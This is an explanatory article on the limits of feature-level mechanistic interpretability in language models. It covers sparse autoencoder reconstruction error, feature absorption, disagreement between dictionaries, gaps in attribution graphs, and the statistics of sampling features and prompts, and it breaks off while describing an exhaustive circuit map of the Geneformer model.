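# What feature-level interpretability misses in large neural networks, and whether circuits can be enumerated exhaustively

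## How features and circuits are found, and what coverage means

Mechanistic interpretability studies how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers record a network's internal activity as it processes an input, look for parts they can name, and alter those parts to see whether the output changes. Feature-level interpretability works with features, which are small units of activity that researchers treat as each representing one thing, such as a topic, a grammatical role or a repeated name. A large language model may have millions of features, and most studies examine a small number of them on a small set of inputs. What these studies miss, and whether an exhaustive study is possible, depends on how the methods work.

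Most of these networks are transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from one token's position to another's, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that transforms the vector at each position separately. Every component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which later components take as input. The model converts the final total into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

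### Why researchers look for features instead of reading neurons

Reading a network neuron by neuron works badly because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context.

One explanation is that meaning sits in combinations of neurons. The blog Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with three neurons: 1 and 2 firing together mean cat, 1 and 3 mean chair, and 2 and 3 mean bread. Neuron 1's activity alone is not enough to tell cat from chair. Written as vectors, the directions for cat, chair and bread are (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Multiplying the neurons' activity by one of these directions, entry by entry, and adding the results measures how strongly that concept is present.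 Bread scores 2 when bread is present and 1 when only cat or only chair is, so a cut-off of 1.5 separates them.

The scheme breaks down when too many features are active at once. If cat and chair are both present, the activity is (2, 1, 1), and bread scores 2 although there is no bread. This is called interference, and it stays tolerable only if features are sparse, meaning that few are active on any one input.

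In exchange, the network gains room for more features. Three neurons form only three pairs, but a hundred form 4,950, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) notes that the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The paper calls it superposition when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition, as in the cat, chair and bread example, which has three features for three neurons.

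A feature usually means a direction in activation space rather than a single neuron, but no definition satisfies everyone. Elhage and colleagues considered three: any function of the input, any property a human would recognise, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a feature's activity must both predict a concept and influence what the model does with that concept. Calling something a feature is then a causal claim, which requires an intervention to check.

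### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The combinations are far too numerous to find by hand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that learns them from recorded activity. It has two steps. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes a strength for each entry in a long list of candidate features. The decoder then adds up the features' directions, each multiplied by its strength, to rebuild x. The full list is the dictionary, and it is usually many times longer than x itself. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the result as an exact sum:

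x = f₁(x)·v₁ + f₂(x)·v₂ + … + b + ε(x)

Here vᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is its strength on this input, b is a constant offset, and ε(x) is the error, the part of x the dictionary does not reconstruct. Training minimises the squared size of the error plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the strengths. The penalty pushes most strengths to exactly zero. A larger λ gives fewer active features and usually a larger error.

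If the three neurons above have activations (2.1, 1.0, 1.2) and the offset is zero, an SAE that has learned the three directions might reconstruct the activations as 1 × cat + 1 × chair = (2, 1, 1), with an error of (0.1, 0, 0.2). In real models, the error is large enough to matter. After training, researchers or a language model name each feature by collecting the passages on which it is most active and guessing what they have in common.

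An SAE describes activity at one point in the network, but not the computation between points. That computation is hard to follow through the MLP layers because an SAE feature typically involves many neurons, each with its own nonlinear response. To make it easier to follow, researchers can replace the MLP with a transcoder, which has the same form as an SAE (an encoder, a sparse list of strengths and a decoder) but learns to produce the MLP's output from the MLP's input.

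Transcoders give a cleaner account of how one feature drives another. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, show that an earlier transcoder feature's direct contribution to a later one, at the same token, is the earlier feature's strength on the current input multiplied by the overlap between the direction it writes and the direction to which the later feature responds. The overlap is the same for every input. If the strength is 3 and the overlap is 0.5, the contribution is 1.5. On an input where the earlier feature is inactive, the contribution is 0, but the overlap is still 0.5.

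Their example is a feature for Polish surnames. A test on one sentence might show that it activates some later feature, but would not show whether English surnames do the same, or whether the Polish feature sometimes fires without effect. The overlaps let a researcher list every earlier feature with a direct link to the later one, including those that did not fire on that sentence. The list is only as accurate as the transcoder's approximation, and links through attention heads also depend on the input.

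### One ablation and one denoising test

Names and overlaps suggest what a part of a model does, and researchers check by intervening on the model. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gives a standard example, in which the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A convenient measure of success is the logit of Mary minus the logit of John, which is positive when the model gives Mary the higher probability. The scores that follow are invented.

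In this example, the model scores 3.0 on the original sentence, called the clean one. The corrupted sentence is identical except that Mary does the giving, so the right answer becomes John and the score is −3.0, a gap of 6.0. The researcher suspects that H, an attention head late in the network, copies the right name to the end of the sentence.

In the ablation test, also called noising, the researcher runs the model on the corrupted sentence and saves H's output. The researcher then runs the model on the clean sentence, but replaces H's output with the saved one and lets all later layers compute as usual. If the score comes out at 0.6, the swap has removed 2.4 of the 6.0 points, or 40%, so the model needs H for part of its performance on this sentence.

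Denoising goes in the other direction. The researcher saves H's output from the clean sentence, runs the corrupted sentence, and inserts the clean output at H. If the score rises from −3.0 to 1.8, H has restored 4.8 of the 6.0 points, or 80%.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the two tests are not symmetric. Noising shows whether a part is necessary to keep the behaviour, while denoising shows whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. The percentages can differ widely, for instance because other heads compensate when H fails. Denoising also credits later parts with work done by earlier ones. H's clean output already reflects the earlier layers' work in identifying the repeated name, so patching it in can restore the answer while those layers remain corrupted.

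Researchers also choose the replacement value. Some set a part's output to zero, others to its average over many inputs, and others to its value on a different input, as above. Wang and colleagues object that zero is arbitrary, because later parts may rely on the usual average. The same operations work on single features. To remove the chair feature from the activity (2.1, 1.0, 1.2), a researcher subtracts the feature's strength times its direction, leaves the error term in place, and passes on (1.1, 1.0, 0.2).

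The choice of corrupted sentence limits what the test can detect. The original and corrupted sentences are both in English, mention a store, and call for a name at the end. A head that detects that the next word should be a name produces nearly the same output in both runs, so swapping that output changes almost nothing, however much the model depends on the head. Heimersheim and Nanda add that a patching result holds only for the kind of prompts in the test.

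### Circuits, edges, faithfulness and completeness

Researchers combine the results of single tests to identify a circuit, a subset of the network's parts and connections that accounts for one behaviour. The parts may be whole attention heads and MLPs, or features, in which case Marks and colleagues also include the error terms as parts. An edge is a measured influence of one part on a later one. To measure the influence of an earlier head D on H, a researcher replaces only what H receives from D and leaves D's other connections alone. If the score then falls from 3.0 to 1.2, the edge's influence is 1.8 points.

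*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes the usual search. It starts at the output, tests every incoming edge, keeps those that matter, and repeats this for the parts those edges come from. Each test requires a run of the model, which becomes impractical when the parts are features. Marks and colleagues therefore estimate effects from gradients. They calculate how the score would respond to a tiny change in a feature and scale that up to the full change. The simplest version needs two forward passes and one backward pass for all features together, but loses some accuracy. The resulting circuit also depends on the choice of parts, the method of selecting edges and the measure used, so *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) treats "circuit" as an operational term.

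Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit on its own reproduces the full model's behaviour. Researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and look at the score. Marks and colleagues express it as a ratio:

faithfulness = (circuit − empty) / (full model − empty)

The "empty" score is the score with every part ablated. If the full model scores 3.0, the circuit 2.5 and the empty network 0.5, faithfulness is (2.5 − 0.5) / (3.0 − 0.5), or 80%.

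A faithful circuit can still leave things out. Suppose D detects the repeated name, and two heads, A and B, can each turn that information into the answer Mary. The circuit made of D and A reproduces the full score of 3.0, so measuring its faithfulness doesn't reveal that B is missing. A circuit is complete if it includes every part that can produce the behaviour. Wang and colleagues test completeness by removing the same parts from the circuit and from the full model, and requiring that the two scores stay close for every possible choice of parts. Removing A reveals that the circuit is incomplete, because the circuit's score drops to 0 while the full model still scores 3.0 through B.

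Marks and colleagues use a check that takes less computation. They remove the whole circuit and see whether the rest of the model can still do the task. In this example it cannot, because B depends on D, which has been removed, so the circuit would pass as complete although B is missing. Wang and colleagues' check detects that B is missing but takes much more computation, since a circuit of 20 parts has over a million subsets to remove.

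### Coverage as a chain of four questions

Faithfulness and completeness concern one circuit and one behaviour. Coverage is the share of a network's features, interactions and inputs that a study has examined. (Barez and colleagues use "behavioural coverage" more narrowly, for the share of prompts on which the chosen parts have a noticeable effect.)

If a feature marks a name as already mentioned, four things have to go right for someone to find out what it does.

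- Does the dictionary contain the feature? Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that a dictionary may be too small to hold every concept, or its training text too narrow to include the relevant one.
- Did the researchers examine the feature? A dictionary with a million entries gives them a million candidates, and they may look at a few hundred.
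- Did they test it together with the right other features? If a second feature carries the same information, removing either one alone may change nothing.
- Did the test inputs trigger it? On a sentence without repeated names the feature's strength is zero, and removing zero has no effect.

If the answers are independent of one another, the shares multiply. With invented figures, starting from 1,000 features:

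| Condition | Share that meets it | Features left |
|---|---|---|
| In the dictionary | 80% | 800 |
| Examined | 50% | 400 |
| Tested with the right others | 10% | 40 |
| Triggered by the test inputs | 50% | 20 |

That leaves 2%, even though three of the four shares are at least one half. Raising the smallest share would help most. A perfect dictionary would increase the total only to 2.5%, while doubling the share of features tested together with the right other features would increase it to 4%.

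Assuming independence simplifies the calculation, but real studies violate the assumption in both directions. Researchers often pick features because they are active on the test prompts. If the prompts trigger every feature that researchers examine, the total is 4%. But features that act only in combination may be active mainly on rare inputs. If the prompts trigger only a tenth of the features that reach the last step, the total is 0.4%. If the four overall shares are fixed as in the table and nothing is known about how they overlap, the true total could be anywhere from zero to 10%.

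A circuit can be correct even when coverage is low. For example, it can reproduce 80% of the model's performance on sentences about Mary and John when researchers have examined only a tiny fraction of the network, because that behaviour may need only a tiny fraction. But researchers cannot infer from such a circuit what the rest of the network contains. A feature must also be in the dictionary before researchers can select it, combine it with others or notice when it fires. If it is missing, its effects end up in the error term.

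## Features that the dictionary never captures

A dictionary misses much of what a model represents, even before anyone uses it to trace circuits. It doesn't fully reconstruct the model's activity, and it lacks features for rare concepts. Its general features fail to activate in some cases where more specific features activate instead. Two dictionaries for the same model can also contain largely different features.

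### Reconstruction error

Some researchers call the error term ε(x) dark matter. If it consisted only of features that the dictionary had no room for, a larger dictionary would eventually remove it. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) tested this idea on published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using activations from about 247,000 tokens.

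Researchers fitted a linear map, a fixed matrix that multiplies the activation x, to predict the dictionary's reconstruction error. Such a map should be able to predict a missing feature that has its own direction, because the feature's contribution to x grows in proportion to its strength and the matrix can extract that contribution. It cannot fully predict an error that depends on x in a more complicated way, such as through the product of two features' strengths. The linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary and the layer, and about half in a typical case.

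The linearly predictable part of a dictionary's error shrinks as the dictionary gets longer. In the middle layers, the rest of the error stayed roughly constant as long as the number of active features per token did. As a made-up example, a dictionary might leave 30% of the variance unexplained, half of it linearly predictable. A dictionary many times longer might cut the predictable half from 15% to 5%, but the other 15% would remain, so the total would fall only to 20%. Engels and colleagues assume that the remainder stays constant beyond the sizes they tested. In several other layers it fell somewhat with size, so this pattern may not hold everywhere.

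The remainder affects the model's output. When Engels and colleagues put either part of the error back into the model, its predictions improved roughly in proportion to that part's size. It is less clear what the remainder consists of. The researchers trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE for the remainder left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were slightly less interpretable. The five-point gap suggests that the remainder contains fewer missing features than the linear part, but it may still contain some.

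Large SAEs also tend to have trouble reconstructing the same tokens that small SAEs do, so a researcher cannot count on a larger dictionary to cover the passages that a smaller one missed.

### Concepts too rare to get an entry

Some of the error consists of features missing from the dictionary, largely because they are rare. Training minimises the average loss over a large body of text, so an entry lowers the loss most when it represents something common. Suppose that omitting a feature adds 1 unit of error each time the feature occurs, while representing it adds 0.2 units of sparsity penalty. Over a million tokens, an entry for a feature that occurs once in every thousand lowers the total loss by 800 units, while an entry for a feature that occurs only once lowers it by 0.8. A dictionary with N entries will therefore tend to hold the N most common features, however important the others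 are.

Anthropic ran into this limit in 2024, when it trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on its model Claude 3 Sonnet. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Engels and colleagues note that the researchers also studied chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that how often a concept occurs predicts whether a dictionary learns it. A borough without its own feature may still be represented by a combination of more general features, but a researcher who searches the dictionary for that borough will not find it.

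Expanding a dictionary from 1 million to 34 million features adds fewer than 33 million new concepts, because some of the new entries are finer versions of features the smaller dictionary already had. For example, one feature for words that start with L may split into two, one for uppercase and one for lowercase.

### Absorption of general features by specific ones

Feature splitting of that kind is easy to spot because both halves have clear labels. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a variant that is harder to notice. A dictionary entry that seems to mean "starts with S" fires on most words that start with S, but not on "short". An entry for "short" carries the first-letter information instead.

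The sparsity penalty produces this result whenever one feature always implies another. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and w the direction for the word "short", perpendicular and each of length 1. On the token "short" both features are present, and the activity is s + w. A dictionary with separate entries for s and w needs a strength of 1 on each, for a penalty of 2λ. If the dictionary instead replaces w with an entry pointing halfway between s and w, that entry alone rebuilds s + w exactly with a strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Reconstruction is perfect in both cases, so training favours the dictionary with the lower penalty, in which the "starts with S" entry is inactive on "short".

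Chanin and colleagues tested feature absorption in a simulation with four perpendicular features in a 50-dimensional space. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four entries recovered all of them. When one feature could occur only alongside another, the entry for the general feature stopped activating only on inputs that contained the specific one, and the entry for the specific feature came to represent both. Absorption can therefore occur even when the data meet the usual assumptions that features are linear directions and sparsely active.

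It also occurs in real models. The researchers asked Gemma 2 2B for the first letters of words and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples, to detect each letter in the model's activations. On "short", ablating the dictionary entry for that word had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to answer S. When they first removed the part of the entry's direction along the probe's direction for S, the ablation no longer had a significant effect. The entry for "short" was therefore supplying the first-letter information that the general feature for S would be expected to supply.

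Absorption appeared in every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds of published ones, and was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their measure is conservative because it counts only cases in which the letter's own entries do not activate at all and one other feature dominates.

Absorption is worse for coverage than an obvious gap because it can mislead a researcher who has found the right feature. The researcher can find "starts with S" in the dictionary, read its examples and agree with the label, then ablate it on "short" and see no change because the feature is already inactive there. They would naturally, but wrongly, conclude that the model does not use the first letter on that input. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic describe a related problem. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during"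 and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Features also became less general as the dictionaries grew.

### Dictionaries that disagree

If SAEs recovered the units a network uses, two SAEs trained on the same network should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched each feature in one dictionary to one in the other, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if both methods chose the same match and both similarities were at least 0.7, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

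For a dictionary of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between training runs. For a smaller dictionary on the much smaller Pythia 160M, the figure was 42%. Among nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight. Many unmatched features had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so each run misses interpretable features that another run would find. Larger dictionaries agreed less with one another. Agreement was higher with longer training, and higher for SAEs trained with a penalty on the sum of feature strengths than for TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features on each token.

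Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much training data matters. They trained SAEs on activations from 5 million to 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE that had seen 500 million. By 25 million tokens, reconstruction was generally very close to the reference. The features were not, as the results for Gemma 2 2B show:

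| Training tokens | Shared with the reference, BatchTopK (a variant of TopK) | Shared with the reference, ReLU (penalty on strengths) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

The 0.7 threshold is strict, and a looser test gives higher numbers. Even at 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder gave the same partner for two thirds of the BatchTopK features. But partners can differ in meaning. In one moderately similar ReLU pair, the feature from the smaller run responded to medical words and its partner to mathematical expressions and code. More data did not reliably reduce absorption either.

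Low reconstruction error is weak evidence that a dictionary lists the right features, since two dictionaries can reconstruct a model's activity about equally well with mostly different lists. Ghosh and colleagues cite a less pessimistic result from Gerasimov and others (June 2026), who found that the features that change from run to run carry little of the information needed for reconstruction and fall into small subspaces that do recur. The unstable features may be different choices of axes for the same subspaces, in which case the information is stable and only its division into features is arbitrary. Either way, examining every entry in one dictionary would not amount to examining every feature of the model.

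### High scores on untrained networks

Nobody has a true list of features to compare with, so researchers often judge dictionaries by automated interpretability scores. A language model receives a feature's description and passages with certain tokens marked, then judges whether the feature is active on the marked tokens. A high score means the description predicts the feature's activity.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this test to networks that had learned nothing. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the parameters with random numbers of the same average and spread, and trained SAEs on the activations. In the largest model, the scores for the random and trained versions overlapped. Reconstruction measures were often similar too. As a control, they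 gave the trained model random noise in place of each word, and the scores fell almost to chance.

A likely reason is that text itself is sparse, since any given word is rare, and a random network may largely preserve that sparsity. An SAE can then learn entries such as "active on this one word", which are easy to describe. The researchers consider it equally possible that random networks create some of the sparse structure themselves, and they leave the question open. They also found that features from random networks responded to one or a few distinct tokens at every depth, while features from trained networks responded to a wider variety in later layers, a difference the scores do not reflect.

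Interpretability scores are weak evidence that a dictionary covers what a model computes. If 90% of a dictionary's features score well, a researcher cannot infer that the dictionary has captured 90% of what the model computes, because a random network, which computes nothing useful, can give a similar figure. The score also covers only features in the dictionary, so a missing feature cannot lower it. The features of trained models can still be meaningful, and in the smallest models the scores did separate trained from random networks. Interventions are better evidence because they measure changes in what the model does. Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparison with random networks and direct measures of how abstract the features are.

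### What Anthropic's attribution graphs leave out

Ameisen and colleagues measured how much is lost when a model's MLPs are replaced with the features of a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. With 10 million features, the replacement model matched an 18-layer research model's most likely next token on 50% of test prompts. They chose prompts that the original model answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the figure excludes the easiest cases.

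To study a single prompt, researchers add the reconstruction errors back to the dictionary's output and draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the possible outputs and the errors. Error nodes have edges to later nodes but none from earlier ones, so a trace back from an output stops when it reaches an error node.

The researchers give each graph two scores. The completeness score is the share of the input to the graph's important nodes that comes from features or tokens rather than errors. (The completeness of a circuit is a different measure, which involves backups.) The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces all the way back to the prompt. In one representative graph, the 10-million-feature transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Losses multiply along a chain. If 80% of the input at each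 step has a known source, only 64% does after two steps. Adding features raised both scores, with diminishing returns. Pruning weak nodes to make a graph readable lowers completeness again.

Averages hide individual prompts that the dictionary captures poorly. In one example, a prompt with scrambled capitals and spelling asked for malware, and the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal features.

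The replacement model may also reach the same output as the original model by different steps. When the researchers changed a feature in both models, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged more with each further layer. Larger transcoders did no better on this test than smaller ones, and in some respects did worse.

A larger dictionary would not close two other gaps. Graphs show only active features, but an inactive feature can also matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default. Features for familiar names suppress them, so an explanation of a confident answer has to include features that are absent from the graph. The method also takes attention patterns as given. When a text mentions Aunt Sally and later stops at "Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph shows the earlier "Sally" promoting this answer, but it does not show that attention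 went to that word because it followed an earlier "Aunt". When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph also did not show how the model picked the right option.

Later work has narrowed the gap in explaining attention. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) explain attention patterns through interactions between features and add these explanations to attribution graphs. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* introduces ACC++, which uses a single run of the model, without a replacement model, to identify the signals that cause a head to attend where it does.

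Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku using a transcoder with 30 million features. They informally estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, which they had chosen themselves. Even in these cases, they say, the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Their work on poetry shows why the failures are hard to interpret. In about half of the poems they examined, they found features for a rhyming word that the model had planned before writing the line. In the other half, they could not tell from the graphs whether the transcoder lacked the right features or the model had not planned.

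### A test on a known mechanism

A mechanism that researchers already understand offers a cleaner test of what a dictionary recovers. In 2023, Michael Hanna and colleagues studied neurons directly, without a dictionary, to work out how the small model GPT-2 completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Certain MLP neurons suppress years earlier than the starting year and promote later ones. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on the same model. They built a graph for the 1711 sentence, selected its most influential features and checked how these behaved across about a hundred starting years.

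The features only partly recovered the known mechanism. Several influential features were active just before larger numbers in ordinary text, as the mechanism would suggest. But the feature with the most influence on the answer 18 mainly promoted years above 60, largely regardless of the starting year, so it would favour 62 even after 1790. Another affected the output only for starting years from 1706 to 1714, and another only for 1711. One feature ranked 14th of 137 although it promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Others, such as one that favoured even numbers after odd ones, had no obvious role in the comparison.

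Goodfire's researchers suggest that selecting features from several prompts might have removed some of these distractors. They also measured each feature's effect on the output separately, which may misrepresent features that work together. Without the earlier work on neurons, a reader of this graph could easily have mistaken a general comparison for a collection of special cases.

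## Tracing only a sample of features and prompts

Even a complete dictionary would contain too many features for researchers to study one by one, so most studies trace a sample. Researchers choose features at random or because they have readable labels, are active on relevant text, or have high attribution scores. Each method leaves out different features.

### Features with readable labels

Researchers often start with features they can name so that they can explain what they find. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, did this with Geneformer, a transformer that reads a cell as a ranked list of its active genes. He scored each feature by the number and strength of its matches in gene-function databases, then traced the 30 highest-scoring features in each of four layers. This rule excludes every feature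 without a match and favours well-studied biology.

The exclusion would matter less if readable features accounted for most of the model's behaviour, but the evidence for that is weak. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models and compared how readable each SAE's features were with how well they steered the model, meaning how far strengthening a feature pushed the output towards its concept. The rank correlation was about 0.3, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. When they kept only the features with the largest effect on the model's predictions, the correlation fell to about 0. These figures compare whole SAEs, so a readable feature could still be more likely to matter than an unreadable one in the same SAE.

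Earlier work on single neurons gave conflicting results. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes studies in which ablating neurons that responded to one class did no more damage than ablating neurons with confusing responses. In another study, ablating neurons selective for linguistic features did more damage than ablating less selective ones.

Labels can also be wrong. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested the most confident descriptions and found that they had high error rates and that the neurons had little or no causal effect on the concepts named.

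### Features that are active on relevant text

Searching for features that fire on a topic finds those that detect it in the input, which often differ from the ones that affect the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, drew 100 features at random from each layer of two Gemma 2 models and gave each feature two scores. The input score measures whether the words that activate a feature match the words its direction promotes. The output score measures whether strengthening the feature makes the model more likely to produce those words.

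Few features had both high input scores and high output scores. In the first half of the layers, most had high input scores and output scores near zero, and in the last third the pattern reversed. One early feature fired reliably on the word "primary", but strengthening it had no useful effect before the model began repeating "school". A later feature had an input score of zero but made the model write fluent sentences about hair when strengthened, so a search for features that activate on text about hair would have missed it.

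Ranking features by how closely their activity tracks a behaviour has a similar weakness. Suppose two features always have the same strength, and the output depends only on the second. Both correlate perfectly with the output, but removing the first does not change it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove more generally that observing a model's activity on ordinary prompts does not determine what an intervention will do, unless one makes strong assumptions about the model.

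They also measured the gap on four models. On "In Turkey, people commonly speak", removing the top feature in a statistical ranking barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They picked this example after seeing the results, but the overall figures agree with it. Predictions based on correlation got the direction of a removal's effect right in 17% to 35% of cases, depending on the model, while predictions based on gradients did so in 91% to 97%. Feature sets chosen by gradient also had larger effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation, but they had larger effects than sets chosen by the more elaborate statistical ranking in only three of the four models.

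### Features with high attribution scores

Gradient-based scores, called attribution, are the best of these rules at finding features that affect the output, but they still miss some. *AtP* (2024) identifies two ways a part that matters can score near zero.

One cause of error in gradient estimates is saturation. Suppose an attention head chooses between two words, and a feature gives the right word a lead of 7 in attention score, so that it receives 99.9% of the attention. A tiny change in the lead barely changes that share, so scaling the gradient up to the feature's full removal predicts a loss of only about 0.6 percentage points. The real loss is about 50, because without the lead the head splits its attention evenly. Averaging the gradient over several points between the feature being present and removed, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does, recovers most of the real loss.

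The other source of error is cancellation. If a feature adds 2.0 to the score by one route and subtracts 1.0 by another, its real effect is 1.0. An estimate that puts the second route at −1.9 gives a total of 0.1, and the feature drops off the list. *AtP* reduces this problem by randomly switching off some routes when computing gradients, so that the routes don't cancel out every time. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) scores every part, flags the scores that look unreliable and uses a more compute-intensive calculation to correct only those.

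Researchers then have to set a cut-off. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025), a study of demographic bias, keeps the 100 highest-scoring features per layer because they hold 75% to 85% of the total attribution in most layers. In the first layer they hold only about 30%, so the cut-off discards most of the attribution there. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) adds that features just below a cut-off may look weak alone but matter in combination with features above it.

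Attribution graphs also leave out inactive features, and an intervention can activate some of them. One public TopK dictionary keeps 16 of its 32,768 features at each position, so removing a feature in one layer can change which features the next layer keeps. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested five pairs of public TopK dictionaries and found that removing a single feature changed the next layer's selection in 74% to 89% of cases. The features that entered or left the selection accounted for most of the change in the next layer's feature strengths, and a standard attribution graph omits those that entered.

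Li's correction adds the predicted change to every feature, including inactive ones, and then selects the active features again. On one pair, it cut the median error in predicting the next layer's strengths from 0.739 to 0.121, where 1 is the error from predicting no change. But on a test of subject–verb agreement, predictions of the model's output from the corrected strengths had roughly twice the error of the standard graph. The newly selected features accounted for only 8% of the effect on the output. The correction is needed to list the features that respond to a removal, but may not be needed to explain the output.

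### Random samples

A random sample favours no kind of feature, so we can learn something about the rest of the dictionary from its results, but it is limited by its small size. The calculations below assume a hypothetical mechanism made of five features out of 4,065, the number Kendiukhov later traced in one layer of Geneformer.

| Features drawn | Share of 4,065 | Chance of drawing at least one of the five | Chance of drawing all five |
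|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 1 in 65 billion |
| 406 | 10% | 41% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 2,033 | 50% | 97% | 3% |
| 3,539 | 87% | over 99.9% | 50% |

The relevant column depends on the mechanism. If its parts form a chain, a researcher who draws one may be able to trace the others from it, so the figure to use for a sample of 30 is the 3.6% chance of drawing at least one part. If the parts show an effect only when the researcher removes all five together, the figure to use is the 1 in 65 billion chance of drawing all five.

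Random samples are better at estimating how common something is. When a random sample of n items contains no case of some property, a standard rule puts the highest plausible rate, with 95% confidence, at about 3/n. A researcher who examines 500 random neurons in GPT-2 XL and finds nothing dangerous can conclude only that at most 0.6% of its 307,200 neurons, or about 1,800, are dangerous. This assumes the researcher would recognise a dangerous neuron on seeing it. If they would recognise only half, the limit doubles to 1.2%, or about 3,700.

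The rule is little help when a single neuron is enough to cause harm. The chance that a random sample misses that neuron equals the share of neurons left unexamined, so 95% confidence that no such neuron exists requires examining 95% of them, or 291,840.

### Prompts that never trigger the feature

Researchers also trace only a sample of prompts, which can miss rare features. A feature active on one prompt in a million has about a 90% chance of not activating on any of 100,000 prompts (0.999999^100,000 ≈ 0.905). A researcher needs about 3 million prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and one example is hardly enough to work out what it does.

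A rate of "one in a million" depends on the text being sampled. A feature for a rare chemical might almost never fire on ordinary web pages but fire often on a chemistry forum. Researchers who suspect that a feature exists can write prompts to trigger it, which takes far less work than sampling, but they can't do this for a behaviour nobody has thought of.

Sampling prompts also affects what researchers learn about the features that do fire. Hoang (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in the model's output scores. Few features had an effect in a consistent direction, so a result from one prompt may not hold for another.

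Kendiukhov found a similar dependence in Geneformer. He used the same dictionaries to trace features in 200 cells of K562, a laboratory line of leukaemia cells, and in 200 immune, kidney and lung cells. Ablating a first-layer feature affected an average of 236 layer 5 features in the K562 cells and 75 in the tissue cells. He suggests that the difference arose because he had chosen the features based on labels derived from K562 data.

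### Every active feature in one layer of Geneformer

In a follow-up paper, *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) dropped the label rule and traced 4,065 of the 4,608 features in the dictionary for layer 5 of the model's 18 layers. He kept only features that were active in at least 0.1% of positions. He set these features to zero one at a time in 20 K562 cells, ran the rest of the model and recorded how every feature in layers 6, 11 and 17 changed.

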